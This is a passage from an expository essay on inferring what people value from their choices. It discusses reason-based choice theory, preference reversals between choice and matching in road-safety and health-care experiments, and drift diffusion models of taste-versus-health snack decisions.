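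Dietrich and List avoid treating each bundle of properties as a separate option from the start because, they argue, an observer doesn't know in advance which properties the agent will notice. They also want to be able to say that the guest faces the same medium slice on both plates, even though taking it is rude in one case and polite in the other.

### Adding attributes until everything fits

If an observer can always add another attribute, any set of choices can be made consistent. Suppose a second guest takes the medium slice on Monday, the small one on Tuesday and the large one on Wednesday, all from identical plates. An observer could say that the size he prefers depends on the day of the week. Dietrich and List prove that if the list of attributes includes properties as specific as "this option in this context", their theory fits every possible pattern of choice. They add that the classical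 theory has the same weakness. If the description of an option includes its context, each option occurs in only one context, so no two choices can conflict.

An explanation of this kind is empty. Dietrich and List compare it to answering "I preferred it" when someone asks why you became a teacher and not a banker. They treat the list of properties as a hypothesis about what could plausibly matter to the agent, and say that a theory with a restricted list can be wrong. For example, if only size and politeness matter to the guest, he must be equally willing to take either of two identical medium slices. If he always refuses the one on the left, the hypothesis is false. An observer could save it by adding "on the left" to the list, much as the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to reconcile Newton's theory with Mercury's observed orbit. Dietrich and List argue that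 every science relies on such auxiliary assumptions and that some of them fail. Adding an attribute is justified if it predicts new choices. "Largest on offer" predicts what the guest will do when offered four slices, but a liking for medium slices on Mondays doesn't predict what he will choose on Thursday.

The philosopher John Broome gave a stricter answer in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, proposing that outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences are circular unless staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home when he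 could have gone to Rome. Maurice says it is different, because only the first would be cowardly. On Broome's rule, this defence works only if it is rational to care about that difference. The polite guest easily meets this condition, since it is rational to care about being rude. The second guest doesn't, unless something about Mondays makes medium slices reasonable to want.

Broome's rule blocks the trivial rescues, but applying it requires deciding what it is rational to care about, and many decision theorists don't want to judge people's tastes. The rule is also better suited to judging whether someone is rational than to finding out what they value. A superstitious guest who avoids slices on the left cares about left and right, even though that is silly. To describe what he values, it is better to ask, as Dietrich and List do, what plausibly matters to the agent.

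### Red cups and blue cups

Even a short and plausible list can contain the wrong attribute. Suppose a café serves coffee in red cups and tea in blue ones, and a customer always orders coffee because she likes the taste. A preference for red cups would predict all her orders just as well. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why we shouldn't say that the colour of the cup is the only property motivating her. He complains that Dietrich and List never give an informative account of what makes a property motivating.

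The observer can check this by swapping the cups. If she still orders coffee when it comes in a blue cup and tea comes in a red one, colour alone can't explain her choices. *Reason-Based Rationalization* (Dietrich and List, 2013) describes a similar test. A shopper who takes the larger of two T-shirts may want it because it is blue, so an observer who wants to know whether size matters should look at choices between shirts that differ as little as possible in other ways. In the café, the observer could offer coffee in a red cup against coffee in a blue one, and then coffee against tea in cups of the same colour. If the customer turns out to care about both the drink and the colour, the choice between coffee in blue and tea in red is a trade-off that shows which matters more to her.

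This settles the example as Schwarz tells it, but each swap rules out only one rival explanation. Coffee also differs from tea in caffeine, smell and price, and perhaps in whether the customer's friends drink it. Decaffeinated coffee would separate the taste from the caffeine, but the other differences would need their own tests. In a café that never swaps its cups, the observer can't tell whether the customer is choosing by the drink or by the cup's colour. Dietrich and List describe a similar problem with a voter. If every experienced candidate is old and every inexperienced one is young, a vote for an experienced candidate may be a vote against youth. Their criterion then counts both experience and youth as motivating the voter. It would also count cup colour as motivating the customer until someone served her from a different cup.

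Some attributes go together however the cake is cut. A slice is "not the largest on offer" exactly when taking it "leaves a larger slice for someone else". One guest might care about not appearing greedy and another about what other people get to eat. An observer couldn't tell them apart by rearranging the cake, but can learn something by changing the circumstances. If each guest chose alone in the kitchen before the others had eaten, the one worried about appearances could safely take the largest slice, while the generous one would still leave it.

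But some attributes may coincide in every choice an agent could face. Dietrich and List's example is food described as "80% fat-free" or "20% fat". These are the same food, but people may respond to the descriptions differently. In such cases, choices can show that at least one of the attributes matters but not which. Dietrich and List suggest also looking at what people say about their choices and how their brains respond. What agents feel may help too. The generous guest would presumably be pleased to see a child get the largest slice, while the one who cares about appearances would only be relieved that nobody had stared at him.

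Even when the observer has the right properties, the choices may not show when each one matters. Another of Dietrich and List's characters, Chocoholic Coco, is indifferent between fruits unless the basket contains a chocolate-covered one, when he takes the largest. The smell of chocolate may make him hungry, so that size starts to matter to him. Or he may always have cared about getting large fruit when there is chocolate around. Both explanations fit the same choices. Dietrich and List prove that whenever their model can explain choices by motives that change with the context, it can also explain them by a fixed set of motives. The fixed set may be long and psychologically odd, so they suggest choosing between explanations partly by simplicity.

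Schwarz suggests that Dietrich and List could define a motivating property as one that is a reason for the agent's preferences. That would rule out the red cup's colour, which isn't the customer's reason for ordering coffee. But as Schwarz notes, they could then no longer explain what reasons are in terms of the properties that motivate choice. This is a problem for the claim that having weights is all there is to valuing. If an observer has to know a person's reasons to decide which attributes get weights, the weights can't be what makes those attributes the person's reasons.

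### Rain and umbrellas

People also give reasons that don't belong on a list of attributes they care about. Someone who carries an umbrella because it is raining has a good reason, but she probably doesn't care about rain for its own sake. Schwarz spells out the outcomes. If she takes the umbrella, it is raining, her arm is in a slightly awkward position, and she stays warm and dry. If she leaves it behind, it is raining, her hands are free, and she gets cold and wet. It rains in both outcomes, so rain can't make one better than the other. She ultimately cares about being warm and dry, and the rain only affects how she can achieve that. Schwarz argues that Dietrich and List's theory covers only reasons that describe what the agent ultimately cares about.

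The two can produce the same pattern of choices. Bhattacharyya and colleagues retell a 1957 example by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which a customer at an unfamiliar restaurant orders fish rather than steak. When the waiter adds that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, the customer switches to steak. He has broken Chernoff's condition in the same way as the polite guest, because an option he doesn't want has reversed his choice. But he doesn't care whether frog's legs are on the menu. He thinks that only good restaurants serve them, and that a good restaurant can be trusted with a steak. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that one can describe what he wants, a well-cooked steak, without mentioning the menu. Any description of what the polite guest wants to avoid has to mention the other slices.

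An observer who gave "frog's legs on the menu" a positive weight would predict the customer's order correctly but misunderstand what he values. Baccelli points out a way to catch this mistake in a similar example of Sen's, about an acquaintance who offers tea and then cocaine as well. Information remains after the option that supplied it is gone, so if the customer learns about the frog's legs and the kitchen then runs out of them, he will still order steak. The polite guest, by contrast, goes back to the small slice as soon as the large one is gone.

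The economist Itai Sher's 2019 paper *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons* presents a formal model in which the weight of a reason, such as the rain, is the difference it makes to the value of an action. Suppose that staying dry in the rain is worth 5 to a walker and that the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella takes away 1. Carrying the umbrella is then better than leaving it by 4 when it rains and worse by 1 when it is dry, so rain makes a difference of 5 in favour of the umbrella compared with dry weather. If she starts out thinking that rain is 20% likely, the umbrella's expected advantage is 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 0. Learning that it is raining raises this to 4, so the rain has a weight of 4 compared with her initial uncertainty. As with the applicant's scaled weights, the number depends on what one compares.

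Such a weight can change even if the person's values don't. If the walker buys a raincoat so good that the umbrella adds only 0.5 to her comfort in the rain, the weight of rain relative to dry weather falls from 5 to 0.5. She stops carrying the umbrella, although she cares about being dry as much as ever. Schwarz suggests that ultimate concerns and facts about how to serve them are both reasons because both affect value or expected value. But a large weight on some feature is good evidence of what a person values only if she cares about the feature itself.

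### From detailed preferences to simple likings

Dietrich and List's theory includes simple properties such as "medium" and "polite", which the finely described preferences of standard decision theory leave out. Thoma argues that those preferences explain very little by themselves. In Thoma's example, a flatmate sees Johanna drink coffee one morning and tea the next, with both drinks available each time. The flatmate knows that she isn't indifferent, because on either day she would have made the same choice even if her drink had been slightly harder to find. To interpret her choices as consistent, the flatmate has to describe the outcomes in more detail, such as coffee on an ordinary day and tea before an important meeting. Adding "largest on offer" to the descriptions of the slices does the same thing. But if someone asked why she drank tea, the flatmate would mention only her wish to stay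 calm for her meeting.

To test how much the detailed preferences explain, Thoma uses a case in which an observer can't guess the simpler desires behind them. A child swaps one card showing a mythical creature for another. An observer could describe both cards in full and record that the child prefers having the new one, but still not know whether the creature is useful in a game, completes a set or just looks nicer. The child may have chosen the new card because of any given feature or in spite of it.

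The guest's choice of the smaller of two slices is ambiguous in the same way. He may have taken it because it was small, if he is on a diet, or despite its size, if he is being polite. An observer can infer which from his choices across more plates, as Thoma recommends, because a dieter keeps taking the small slice while a polite guest moves up a size whenever the host adds a larger one.

Some mentalists would reply that the detailed preferences are real mental states too, formed when a person weighs up simpler likings. Thoma doubts that this usually happens. Someone half asleep may make coffee thinking only of how good it will taste, even though she would have made tea if she'd had an important meeting. Her choices are consistent only when the outcomes are described in detail, but she has never formed an attitude to "coffee on a morning with no meeting, when I'm not running late". If Thoma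 is right, an observer should not look for valuing in the detailed preferences.

The simpler desires also explain more, because they apply in many situations. A wish to stay calm before important meetings can explain an early night as well as a cup of tea. If the guest values good manners, that should affect how he behaves in queues and doorways as well as at dinner. If he seemed to give weight to politeness only when choosing cake, that would be much weaker evidence that he values good manners.

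## Road safety programmes: weights that change with the question

The job applicant's weight for salary came out at 10/13 whether she scored swings or adjusted a salary until two jobs were equally good. But she is invented, and her answers are consistent. Real people often show one weight when they choose between two options and a very different one when they fill in a missing number, even though the attributes and their levels stay the same. The psychologist Amos Tversky and his colleagues Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic reported the best-known example in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988).

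### Two programmes and a missing cost

In one problem, about 600 people die in traffic accidents each year, and a transport ministry is comparing two safety programmes. Programme X would reduce deaths to 500 a year at an annual cost of $55 million, and programme Y would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. X would therefore save 70 more lives a year than Y and cost $43 million more, or about $614,000 for each extra life. Someone should favour X if they think preventing a death is worth more than this, and Y if they think it is worth less.

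When participants chose between the two programmes, about two thirds took X. (The paper's text and table differ slightly on the percentage and the sample size, but about two thirds fits both.) Other participants saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally attractive, a procedure psychologists call matching. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for X.

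A matching answer implies a preference. Suppose the missing number is the cost of X, and an official writes $40 million.

1. For her, X at $40 million is exactly as good as Y.
2. X at $55 million saves the same number of lives for $15 million more, so it is worse than X at $40 million.
3. X at $55 million is therefore worse than Y, and if she has to choose between them she should take Y.

By the same reasoning, an official who writes a figure above $55 million should take X. The argument assumes that she prefers to spend less when the deaths are the same and that her preferences don't run in a circle. It also assumes that she ranks the programmes the same way however she expresses the ranking, a property psychologists call procedure invariance. If these assumptions held and the two groups of participants were alike, about two thirds of the matching answers should have favoured X.

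The safety problem shows a larger gap between choice and matching than usual, but in the usual direction. In another problem, participants were hiring a production engineer and were told that technical knowledge mattered more than human relations. One candidate scored 86 for technical knowledge and 76 for human relations, and the other scored 78 and 91. The first candidate got 65% of the choices but only 34% of the matching answers. Over six problems, the option that was better on the more important attribute averaged 62% in choice and 24% in matching.

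In these comparisons, different people did the choosing and the matching, and they had different information because choosers saw four numbers and matchers saw three. Tversky and his co-authors therefore ran intermediate versions that combined the two tasks, and some participants contradicted themselves within a single question. For example, an official might write that X and Y would be equally good if X cost $40 million, and then choose X at $55 million.

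Slovic had found something similar in 1975, as Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020) describe in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*. His participants filled in the number of home runs that would make one baseball player as valuable as another with a different batting average. In a later session, they chose between the players they had made equal, and they tended to take the one with the better batting average rather than choose at random.

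### The contingent weighting model

Tversky and his co-authors call the more important attribute the prominent one. The prominence effect is the tendency for this attribute to count for more in choice than in matching, which makes choice closer to lexicographic. To describe the effect, they keep the additive model but give it different weights for different procedures:

When choosing: V = a·F(deaths) + b·G(cost)

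When matching: V = c·F(deaths) + d·G(cost)

F and G, which turn deaths and costs into values, are the same in both lines, and only the weights differ. The authors summarise the difference with a ratio, θ, which is the relative weight of the prominent attribute in matching (c/d) divided by its relative weight in choice (a/b). If the two procedures agree, θ is 1. For the safety problem they estimate it at 0.19, so lives counted for about a fifth as much relative to money in matching as in choice.

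If someone finds X and Y equally good when she chooses between them, and her values are linear, she is treating each extra life as worth $614,000. With a θ of 0.19, she would treat it as worth about $117,000 when matching, and would write that X should cost about $20 million. However, nobody in the main experiment gave both answers. The estimate comes from comparing different groups of people and depends on the model being right.

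The model can be tested because it lets the weights vary but not F or G. Suppose an official, when choosing, would add up to $25 million to a $12 million budget to cut deaths from 570 to 535, but only up to $18 million to cut them from 535 to 500. The first cut is then the bigger step on F. In matching, both amounts might shrink, perhaps to $5 million and $4 million, but the amount for the first cut must stay larger because the same weight multiplies both steps. Tversky and his co-authors call this requirement interlocking. Like double cancellation, it concerns only how people rank options, so an observer can check it without knowing F or G.

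### Easy reasons and similar units

One explanation for the prominence effect is that people want to be able to justify their choices. "It saves more lives" is enough to justify choosing X, even for someone who hasn't decided what a life is worth. But it doesn't help someone who has to fill in a cost, because it doesn't supply a number.

The other explanation is that an attribute gains weight when it resembles the form of the answer, an effect called compatibility. An answer in dollars draws attention to costs, while a choice between X and Y suits a simple comparison, such as which programme saves more people. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990), in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, tested the idea on predictions. They gave 77 students the 1986 market value, in dollars, and the 1987 profit rank of each of twelve large companies. Half the students predicted each company's 1987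 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by market value. The 1986 market value had a relative weight of 0.64 in the dollar predictions and 0.32 in the rank predictions.

These students were trying to predict accurately, not express values, and the best predictions won a $75 prize. The units of the answer still halved or doubled a weight. Some of this probably came from starting at the dollar figure and adjusting it too little. To rule this out, Slovic and colleagues asked other students only which of two people would do better in a history course. One person had a higher grade in other courses, and the other had a higher class rank. Students chose the person with the higher grade 56% of the time when asked about grades in history and 49% of the time when asked about rank. So compatibility can matter without a numerical answer, but the effect was much smaller.

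Compatibility may also explain an older puzzle about bets. Most people would rather play a bet with a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 than one with an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16. But most ask a higher price to sell the bet with the $16 prize. On this account, people give the prize more weight when they set a price because both are in dollars. About half of the people in such experiments state prices that conflict with their choices, and researchers have found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

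### Fixed values and a changing rule

People might also reverse their preferences because they combine the same values differently when the question changes. In *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum (1992) propose that people add the value of the prize to the value of the probability when they rate how attractive a bet is, but multiply the two when they say what they would pay for it.

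About 40 students in each of four groups judged the same 36 bets, either by rating them from 0 to 80 or by stating the most they would pay to play. In one pair of groups, a 94% chance of $3 got a higher average rating than a 5% chance of $56.70, by 55 to 42, but a lower average price, by $2.03 to $3.12. Contingent weighting can explain this reversal by giving prizes more weight in the prices. It has more trouble with the sizes of the steps. For the prices:

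- The students would pay $0.53 for a 17% chance of $3 but $0.35 for a 5% chance of $5.40. Raising the chance from 5% to 17% was therefore worth more than raising the prize from $3 to $5.40.
- They would pay $2.50 for a 52% chance of $5.40 but $2.03 for a 94% chance of $3. Raising the chance from 52% to 94% was therefore worth less than the same rise in the prize.

So in the prices, going from 5% to 17% was a bigger step than going from 52% to 94%. The ratings gave the opposite order:

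- A 5% chance of $9.70 got 16.1 and a 17% chance of $3 got 13.8, so going from 5% to 17% was worth less than raising the prize from $3 to $9.70.
- A 94% chance of $3 got 54.6 and a 52% chance of $9.70 got 50.2, so going from 52% to 94% was worth more than that rise in the prize.

Switching from multiplying to adding can reverse the order of the two steps, whereas a new weight for probability would only stretch or shrink both together. Someone who multiplies responds to ratios, so going from 5% to 17%, which more than triples the chance, matters more than going from 52% to 94%, which less than doubles it. Someone who adds responds to differences, so the second step matters more, at 42 percentage points against 12. Mellers and colleagues found a similar reversal for steps in the prize, though for prices that comparison relies on gaps of only 3 and 8 cents.

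This is good evidence against the simple contingent weighting model, at least for ratings and prices of bets. It is weaker evidence that the underlying values stay fixed, because the theory assumes that they do. An observer could also describe both tasks as adding, with different scales for each, just as the choices of the man who multiplied salary by days of holiday also fitted a sum of logarithms. Mellers and colleagues acknowledge that for bets like these, their theory is a special case of a broader model in the 1988 paper, which allows the scales to change. They can defend fixed scales by pointing out that one set of values fits all four groups well, leaving at most 1.4% of the variation in each group's average answers unexplained, though the model had 22 adjustable numbers.

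The adding rule also implies, absurdly, that a 90% chance of winning nothing is more attractive than a 10% chance of winning nothing. When the researchers included losses and prizes of zero, more of the students seemed to multiply in their ratings as well. If so, the rule a person follows depends on both the form of the answer and the other bets in the booklet.

Carelessness alone does not explain the reversals. In *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992) told 24 students that they would play some of the bets for real money, and that in each task they would play the bet they ranked higher. This gave the students every reason to rank the bets the same way each time, but their rankings still reversed. The experiments also included a task in which people said which of two bets they preferred and how strongly. To describe those answers,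 the researchers let an attribute's weight depend on how much the two bets differed on it. So although they explained ratings and prices by a change of rule, they returned to changing weights for the task most like choosing between X and Y.

These studies of bets did not compare choosing a programme with filling in its cost, so they don't settle what happened in the safety problem, but a change of rule is plausible there too. Some people who chose X may have looked only at the deaths, in which case they used no rate of substitution between lives and money. People who fill in a cost have to consider the amount of money.

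### Later experiments

The largest recent tests use Slovic's design from 1975, in which people choose between options they have already adjusted to be equally attractive. Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,217 Swedish adults and 131 international experts on health-care priorities for *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*. In one scenario, about 1,000 cancer patients needed treatment. One treatment cost a million kronor per patient and killed 1% of them, while the other killed nobody. Participants gave the cost at which the safer treatment would be as attractive as the other, and later chose between the two at that cost. Across this scenario and one about back surgery, the public chose the safer treatment 92% of the time and the experts 84%.

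These percentages are higher than the two thirds who chose X in 1988, but they don't show a bigger effect. If a person considers two options equal, even a slight preference for safety is enough to decide between them. Someone could mean what she wrote in the matching task, use safety to break the tie, and be consistent. Persson and colleagues accept that their results show how common the effect is, not how large it is, and suggest asking how much more the safer treatment would have to cost before people gave it up. They also had to drop many answers. In the cancer scenario, only 660 of the 1,217 members of the public gave the safer treatment a higher cost than the riskier one. The researchers think most of the others were protesting against the question, perhaps because they objected to putting a price on lives.

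Erlandsson and colleagues used the same design for aid projects, with 1,007 participants in Sweden and 605 in the United States. In the Swedish study, 88% of the matching answers implied equal value for male and female patients. The choice task came at least a month later, and only 150 people gave usable answers. Of the 135 who had valued the sexes equally, 84% chose to help the women, although the instructions encouraged anyone who found the projects equally attractive to flip a coin. The order of the projects may explain part of this, since 61% of participants also picked the first of two identical projects. In the American study the researchers varied the order, and over 80% still helped the women.

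The need to justify an answer could distort matching here as much as it could distort choice. Writing "100 men" opposite "100 women" is the easiest answer to defend, whatever the person feels. If she then chooses the women, she may have a real preference that she was reluctant to put into numbers, or she may only be breaking a tie.

*Studying the prominence effect amid the COVID-19 crisis* repeated the safety problem more closely, with a more mixed result. Costs were in pounds, and some participants took the role of a treasury or health official. In the matching task, between 95% and 98% of each group thought £55 million was too much for X. In the choice task, 31% of the treasury group, 41% of the health group and 47% of a control group with no role chose X. X was still far more popular in choice than in matching, but no group gave it a majority, unlike the participants in 1988. The treasury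 and control groups together had only 142 members, so the percentages are not precise.

The effect of the roles fits the idea that people choose what they can justify, because a treasury official has an obvious reason to take the cheaper programme. The roles hardly affected matching, but they could not have changed it much, since nearly everyone already thought X too expensive.

It isn't always clear in advance which attribute will gain weight when the procedure changes. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, ran three studies with 500 people in total, comparing more effective treatments with ones that gave patients a better quality of life. Effectiveness counted for more in matching than in choice or rating. This is the reverse of the prominence effect if effectiveness is the more important attribute, as one might expect. The result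 fits the effect if quality of life matters more to people, but researchers would have to establish that before looking at the choices.

A related compatibility effect has replicated less well. The psychologist Eldar Shafir reported in 1993 that people focus on good features when they choose an option and on bad features when they reject one, so an option with many of both can be chosen more often than the alternative and also rejected more often. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated the experiment with 1,026 people and found no consistent effect. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that the original materials may no longer mean the same to participants. If so, the effect would be hard to rely on when interpreting anyone's choices.

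### What the official's weight is

Suppose an official chooses X at $55 million, then writes that $40 million would make it equal to Y. Her choice implies that she values each extra life at $614,000 or more, but her answer implies a value of $400,000. An observer could conclude that she had no settled weight for lives against money before anyone asked. Slovic and colleagues argue that people's preferences in general are like this, constructed in answering the question instead of looked up. This is easier to believe about the price of a death on the road, which few people ever have to state, than about the walker, who takes the river path most mornings and has had plenty of practice at trading minutes for quiet.

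Even when people construct their preferences, they start from some existing values. The official would not pay extra for a programme that caused more deaths, however she was asked. She may have had a rough range in mind, and the two procedures may have led her to different parts of it.

Alternatively, one procedure may show her true weight and the other distort it. One point in favour of matching is that it makes people compare amounts, as do the best methods for getting weights to respond to ranges. Prices also seem steadier than choices. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* reports 22 studies in which irrelevant features of the situation had less effect on what people would pay than on what they chose. But the paper's explanation is that people who state a price think of what similar things cost in the market. Their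 answers could be steady because market prices are steady, and lives saved on the road have no market price.

The official may have arrived at $40 million in a similar way. Programme Y saves 30 of the 600 lives for $12 million, or $400,000 each. At that price, the 100 lives that X saves would cost exactly $40 million. She may have worked out a fair price from the figures in front of her without consulting her own values.

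The result of matching can also depend on which value participants fill in. In one of the Swedish dilemmas, the patients came from a group of either 200 or 1,000 people in need. Most participants who filled in a number of patients favoured the small group, while most who filled in a survival rate favoured the large one. Erlandsson and colleagues left this dilemma out of their main analysis because of the conflict, though in most of the others it made no difference which value was missing.

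One advantage of using choices is that officials actually do choose between programmes. But if people choose X partly because it is easy to defend, their choices overstate what they would give up for lives when nobody is asking for reasons. One could show the official both of her answers and ask which she stands by. That would be informative, but it is a third procedure, and her answer would give her true weight only if what she endorses on reflection is what she values, an assumption that her choices alone can't support.

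The remaining option is to assign a weight to an agent and a procedure together. A scaled weight already needed a range to be complete, and on this view it also needs the question that produced it. This view fits the experiments best, but it could become empty, like the guest's liking for medium slices on Mondays, if every new question got its own weight. Prominence and compatibility prevent this when they predict which way a weight will move. Lemli and Landy's result suggests that they don't always predict the direction.

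The view is also awkward for anyone who thinks that valuing is just having weights. The official would have to value lives more when she chooses than when she fills in a cost a minute later, and with a θ of 0.19 she would value them five times as much. A defender could say that valuing is her whole pattern of answers across procedures, but then no single number measures how much she values lives.

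If weights are only evidence of what an agent values, the change in them is a smaller problem. Both of her answers show that she would spend tens of millions of dollars to prevent deaths. People can also still be compared if they answer the same question. An observer can compare the treasury group's choices with the control group's, but would learn very little about who cares more about road deaths by comparing a treasury official who filled in a cost with a health official who chose a programme.

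## Snacks, taste and health: the same weight from different processes

People who answer the same question can still arrive at the same weight in different ways. Psychologists have studied this with snacks, because people know which snacks they find tasty and have a fair idea of which are healthy, and the two often conflict. When someone's choices give health a low weight, the person may not care much about health, or health may have entered the decision late. A person's choices can also yield weights even if the person never weighs one attribute against another.

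### Rating snacks and choosing between them

In *Dietary self-control is related to the speed with which attributes of healthfulness*, Sullivan, Hutcherson and colleagues (2015) asked 28 students to fast for four hours. The students then rated 160 foods, including fruit, sweets and crisps, from −2 to 2 for taste and again for health. After reading a short text about healthy eating, they made 280 choices between two foods. They knew they would get the food they had picked in one randomly selected choice, so they had reason to treat every choice as real.

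When one food was healthier and the other tastier, the students took the healthier one 25% of the time on average, though individuals ranged from 2% to 78%. The researchers call this percentage a measure of self-control. (That is a generous name for it, since a student who has no interest in health and takes the cake isn't failing at anything.)

To get weights, the researchers fitted a formula to each student's choices. Leaving out a constant, it is:

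log-odds of taking the right-hand food = a × (its advantage in taste) + b × (its advantage in health)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of taking the right-hand food divided by the chance of taking the left-hand one. Suppose a student's weights are 1 for taste and 0.5 for health, and the right-hand food is one point tastier but one point less healthy. The log-odds are then 0.5, so the student takes that food about 62% of the time. Weights differ considerably between groups. In a study with 100 decisions, each about whether to eat a single food, *BOLD activity during emotion reappraisal positively correlates with dietary self-control success* reports average weights of 1.47 for taste and 1.46 for health.

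### Evidence that builds up over time

That formula treats a choice as if it happened all at once. The drift diffusion model describes it as a process. A running total starts near zero, and at each moment the attributes push it towards one food or the other while random noise jogs it about. When the total reaches an upper threshold the person takes one food, and when it reaches a lower threshold the person takes the other. In each small step of time:

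change in total = (taste strength × difference in taste + health strength × difference in health) × length of step + noise

The noise explains why someone may choose differently from the same pair on another day. The thresholds explain why close decisions take longer, since a weak push needs more time to reach one. Researchers can therefore fit the model to response times as well as choices. In *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations*, Tusche and Hutcherson fitted it to the choices of 36 people, who first chose naturally and were then instructed to focus on health. The instructions raised the average strength of health in the model from about zero to 0.012 and lowered the strength of taste from 0.016 to 0.004. Healthy choices rose from 44% to 79%.

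In this version, both attributes start to influence the choice at the same moment. The time-varying version gives each attribute a starting time as well as a strength, and an attribute has no influence before its starting time.

Suppose Ana and Ben each choose between an apple and a slice of cake. The apple is one point healthier and the cake one point tastier. There is no noise, and each person takes whichever food is ahead when time runs out. For both, taste has a strength of 0.4 from the start. Health has a strength of 0.5 from the start for Ana, but for Ben it has a strength of 1.0 and starts half a second later. Each attribute's contribution is its strength multiplied by the time since it started.

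| Time allowed | Taste (both) | Health (Ana) | Health (Ben) | Ana takes | Ben takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a second | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | Apple | Cake |
| One second | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Apple | Apple |
| Two seconds | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Apple | Apple |

An observer who saw only one-second decisions would infer that Ana and Ben put the same weight on health. If each had half a second to decide, Ben would seem not to care about health at all, and if each had two seconds, he would seem to care about it more than Ana does.

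Outside the laboratory, people usually stop when they have made up their minds, not when a clock runs out. Sullivan and Huettel (2021), in *Healthful choices depend on the latency and rate of information accumulation*, give an example with thresholds at 1 for the tasty food and −1 for the healthy one. Taste starts at 0.2 seconds and pushes the total up by 5 a second, while health pushes it down by 6.3 a second. Without noise, it works out like this:

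- If health starts at 0.3 seconds, the total has reached 0.5 by then. It then falls by 1.3 a second and reaches −1 after about 1.45 seconds, so the person takes the healthy food.
- If health starts at 0.5 seconds, the total has already reached 1 at 0.4 seconds. The person takes the tasty food before health has counted for anything, although health is the stronger of the two.

### Following the mouse

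To find out when each attribute starts to matter, Sullivan and colleagues had the students make most of their choices by moving a computer mouse from the bottom of the screen to one of two foods in the top corners. They divided each movement into 101 equal slices of time and worked out how much the differences in taste and health affected the cursor's direction in each slice.

Across the group, taste had a lasting effect from slice 55 and health from slice 67. Health never had a detectable lasting effect for 32% of the students. For the rest, its effect began later than that of taste by about 9% of the decision on average, which Sullivan and colleagues put at 195 milliseconds. That figure is approximate, since 9% of the average response time of 1.8 seconds is nearer 165 milliseconds. *Developmental Changes in Food Perception and Preference* reports another mouse-tracking experiment, in which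 taste began to affect choices at 899 milliseconds and health at 1,044.

The delay between taste and health was much longer in the half of the group that rarely took the healthier food. For these students, taste first had an effect at slice 56 and health at slice 85, compared with slices 60 and 67 for the other half. Differences in timing accounted for 39% of the variation in healthy choices across all the students. Excluding those for whom health never had an effect lowered this to 29%.

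These percentages may be too high, because a weak influence takes longer to detect than a strong one even if both begin together. To address this, Sullivan and colleagues also estimated the starting times from how quickly each attribute approached its own final level of influence. On that measure, timing accounted for only 13% of the variation, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Because the experiment included so few students, it is better evidence that timing matters than of the size of its effect.

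Timing also accounted for 49% of the variation in the students' final weighting of health relative to taste. In Caltech's *Cake or Carrots*, one of the researchers objects to the usual assumption that people who eat badly "just value health less and that's the end of the story."

### Separating timing from strength

Sullivan and Huettel estimated strength and starting time together, which the mouse experiment did not do, using the choices and response times of 79 people. On average, taste began to affect the choice at 409 milliseconds and health at 866, and taste was more than three times as strong as health. An attribute's strength did not correlate significantly with its starting time, so the people for whom health started late were not simply those for whom it was weak.

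The largest test combined four experiments with 272 people. In *Dissociable mechanisms govern when and how strongly reward attributes affect decisions*, Maier, Raja Beharelle and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the mouse experiment and added three others. They first simulated choosers who began considering the two attributes at different times, then fitted the ordinary model, which assumes that both start together. When one attribute had a head start, the model tended to overestimate its weight.

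In one of the experiments, 33 people said whether they wanted to eat each of 180 foods. Before every block of ten, a cue told them to consider health, consider taste or choose naturally, though the instructions stressed that they should always choose what they preferred. The health cue raised the average strength of health's influence on choices from 0.33 to 1.11. It also made that influence begin earlier, 0.06 seconds before taste's instead of 0.42 seconds after. Some participants changed only in strength and others only in timing.

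The cue shows that both can change within minutes, but they changed together on average, so it doesn't show that they are separate. Maier and colleagues used brain stimulation to test whether they are. They had 174 people who were trying to eat healthily choose between healthier and tastier foods, before and during a weak electric current over the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that earlier studies had linked to self-control. For 57 people, the current ran in the direction that researchers expect to dampen activity, and for 58 it ran in the opposite direction. The other 59 had a sham treatment, in which the current stopped after five seconds.

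The dampening current cut healthy choices by 5.7 percentage points. It raised the strength of taste by 0.14, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.25, but shifted the relative starting time of health by only 0.02 seconds, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.14. The increase in taste's strength was 0.21 larger than in the sham group, but the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.42, so the evidence is not overwhelming. The opposite current had no clear effect. The dampening current changed strength without detectably changing timing, but none of the experiments found a treatment that changed timing alone.

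Maier and colleagues also found that health began to affect choices later than taste for only 48% of the 272 people. Much of this result comes from who took part. In the three groups without a health goal, taste came first on average, while the healthy eaters in the stimulation experiment tended to consider health first. Outside food choice too, an attribute can affect a decision earlier without having more weight. *Older adults process the probability of winning sooner but weigh it less* reports an example from lotteries.

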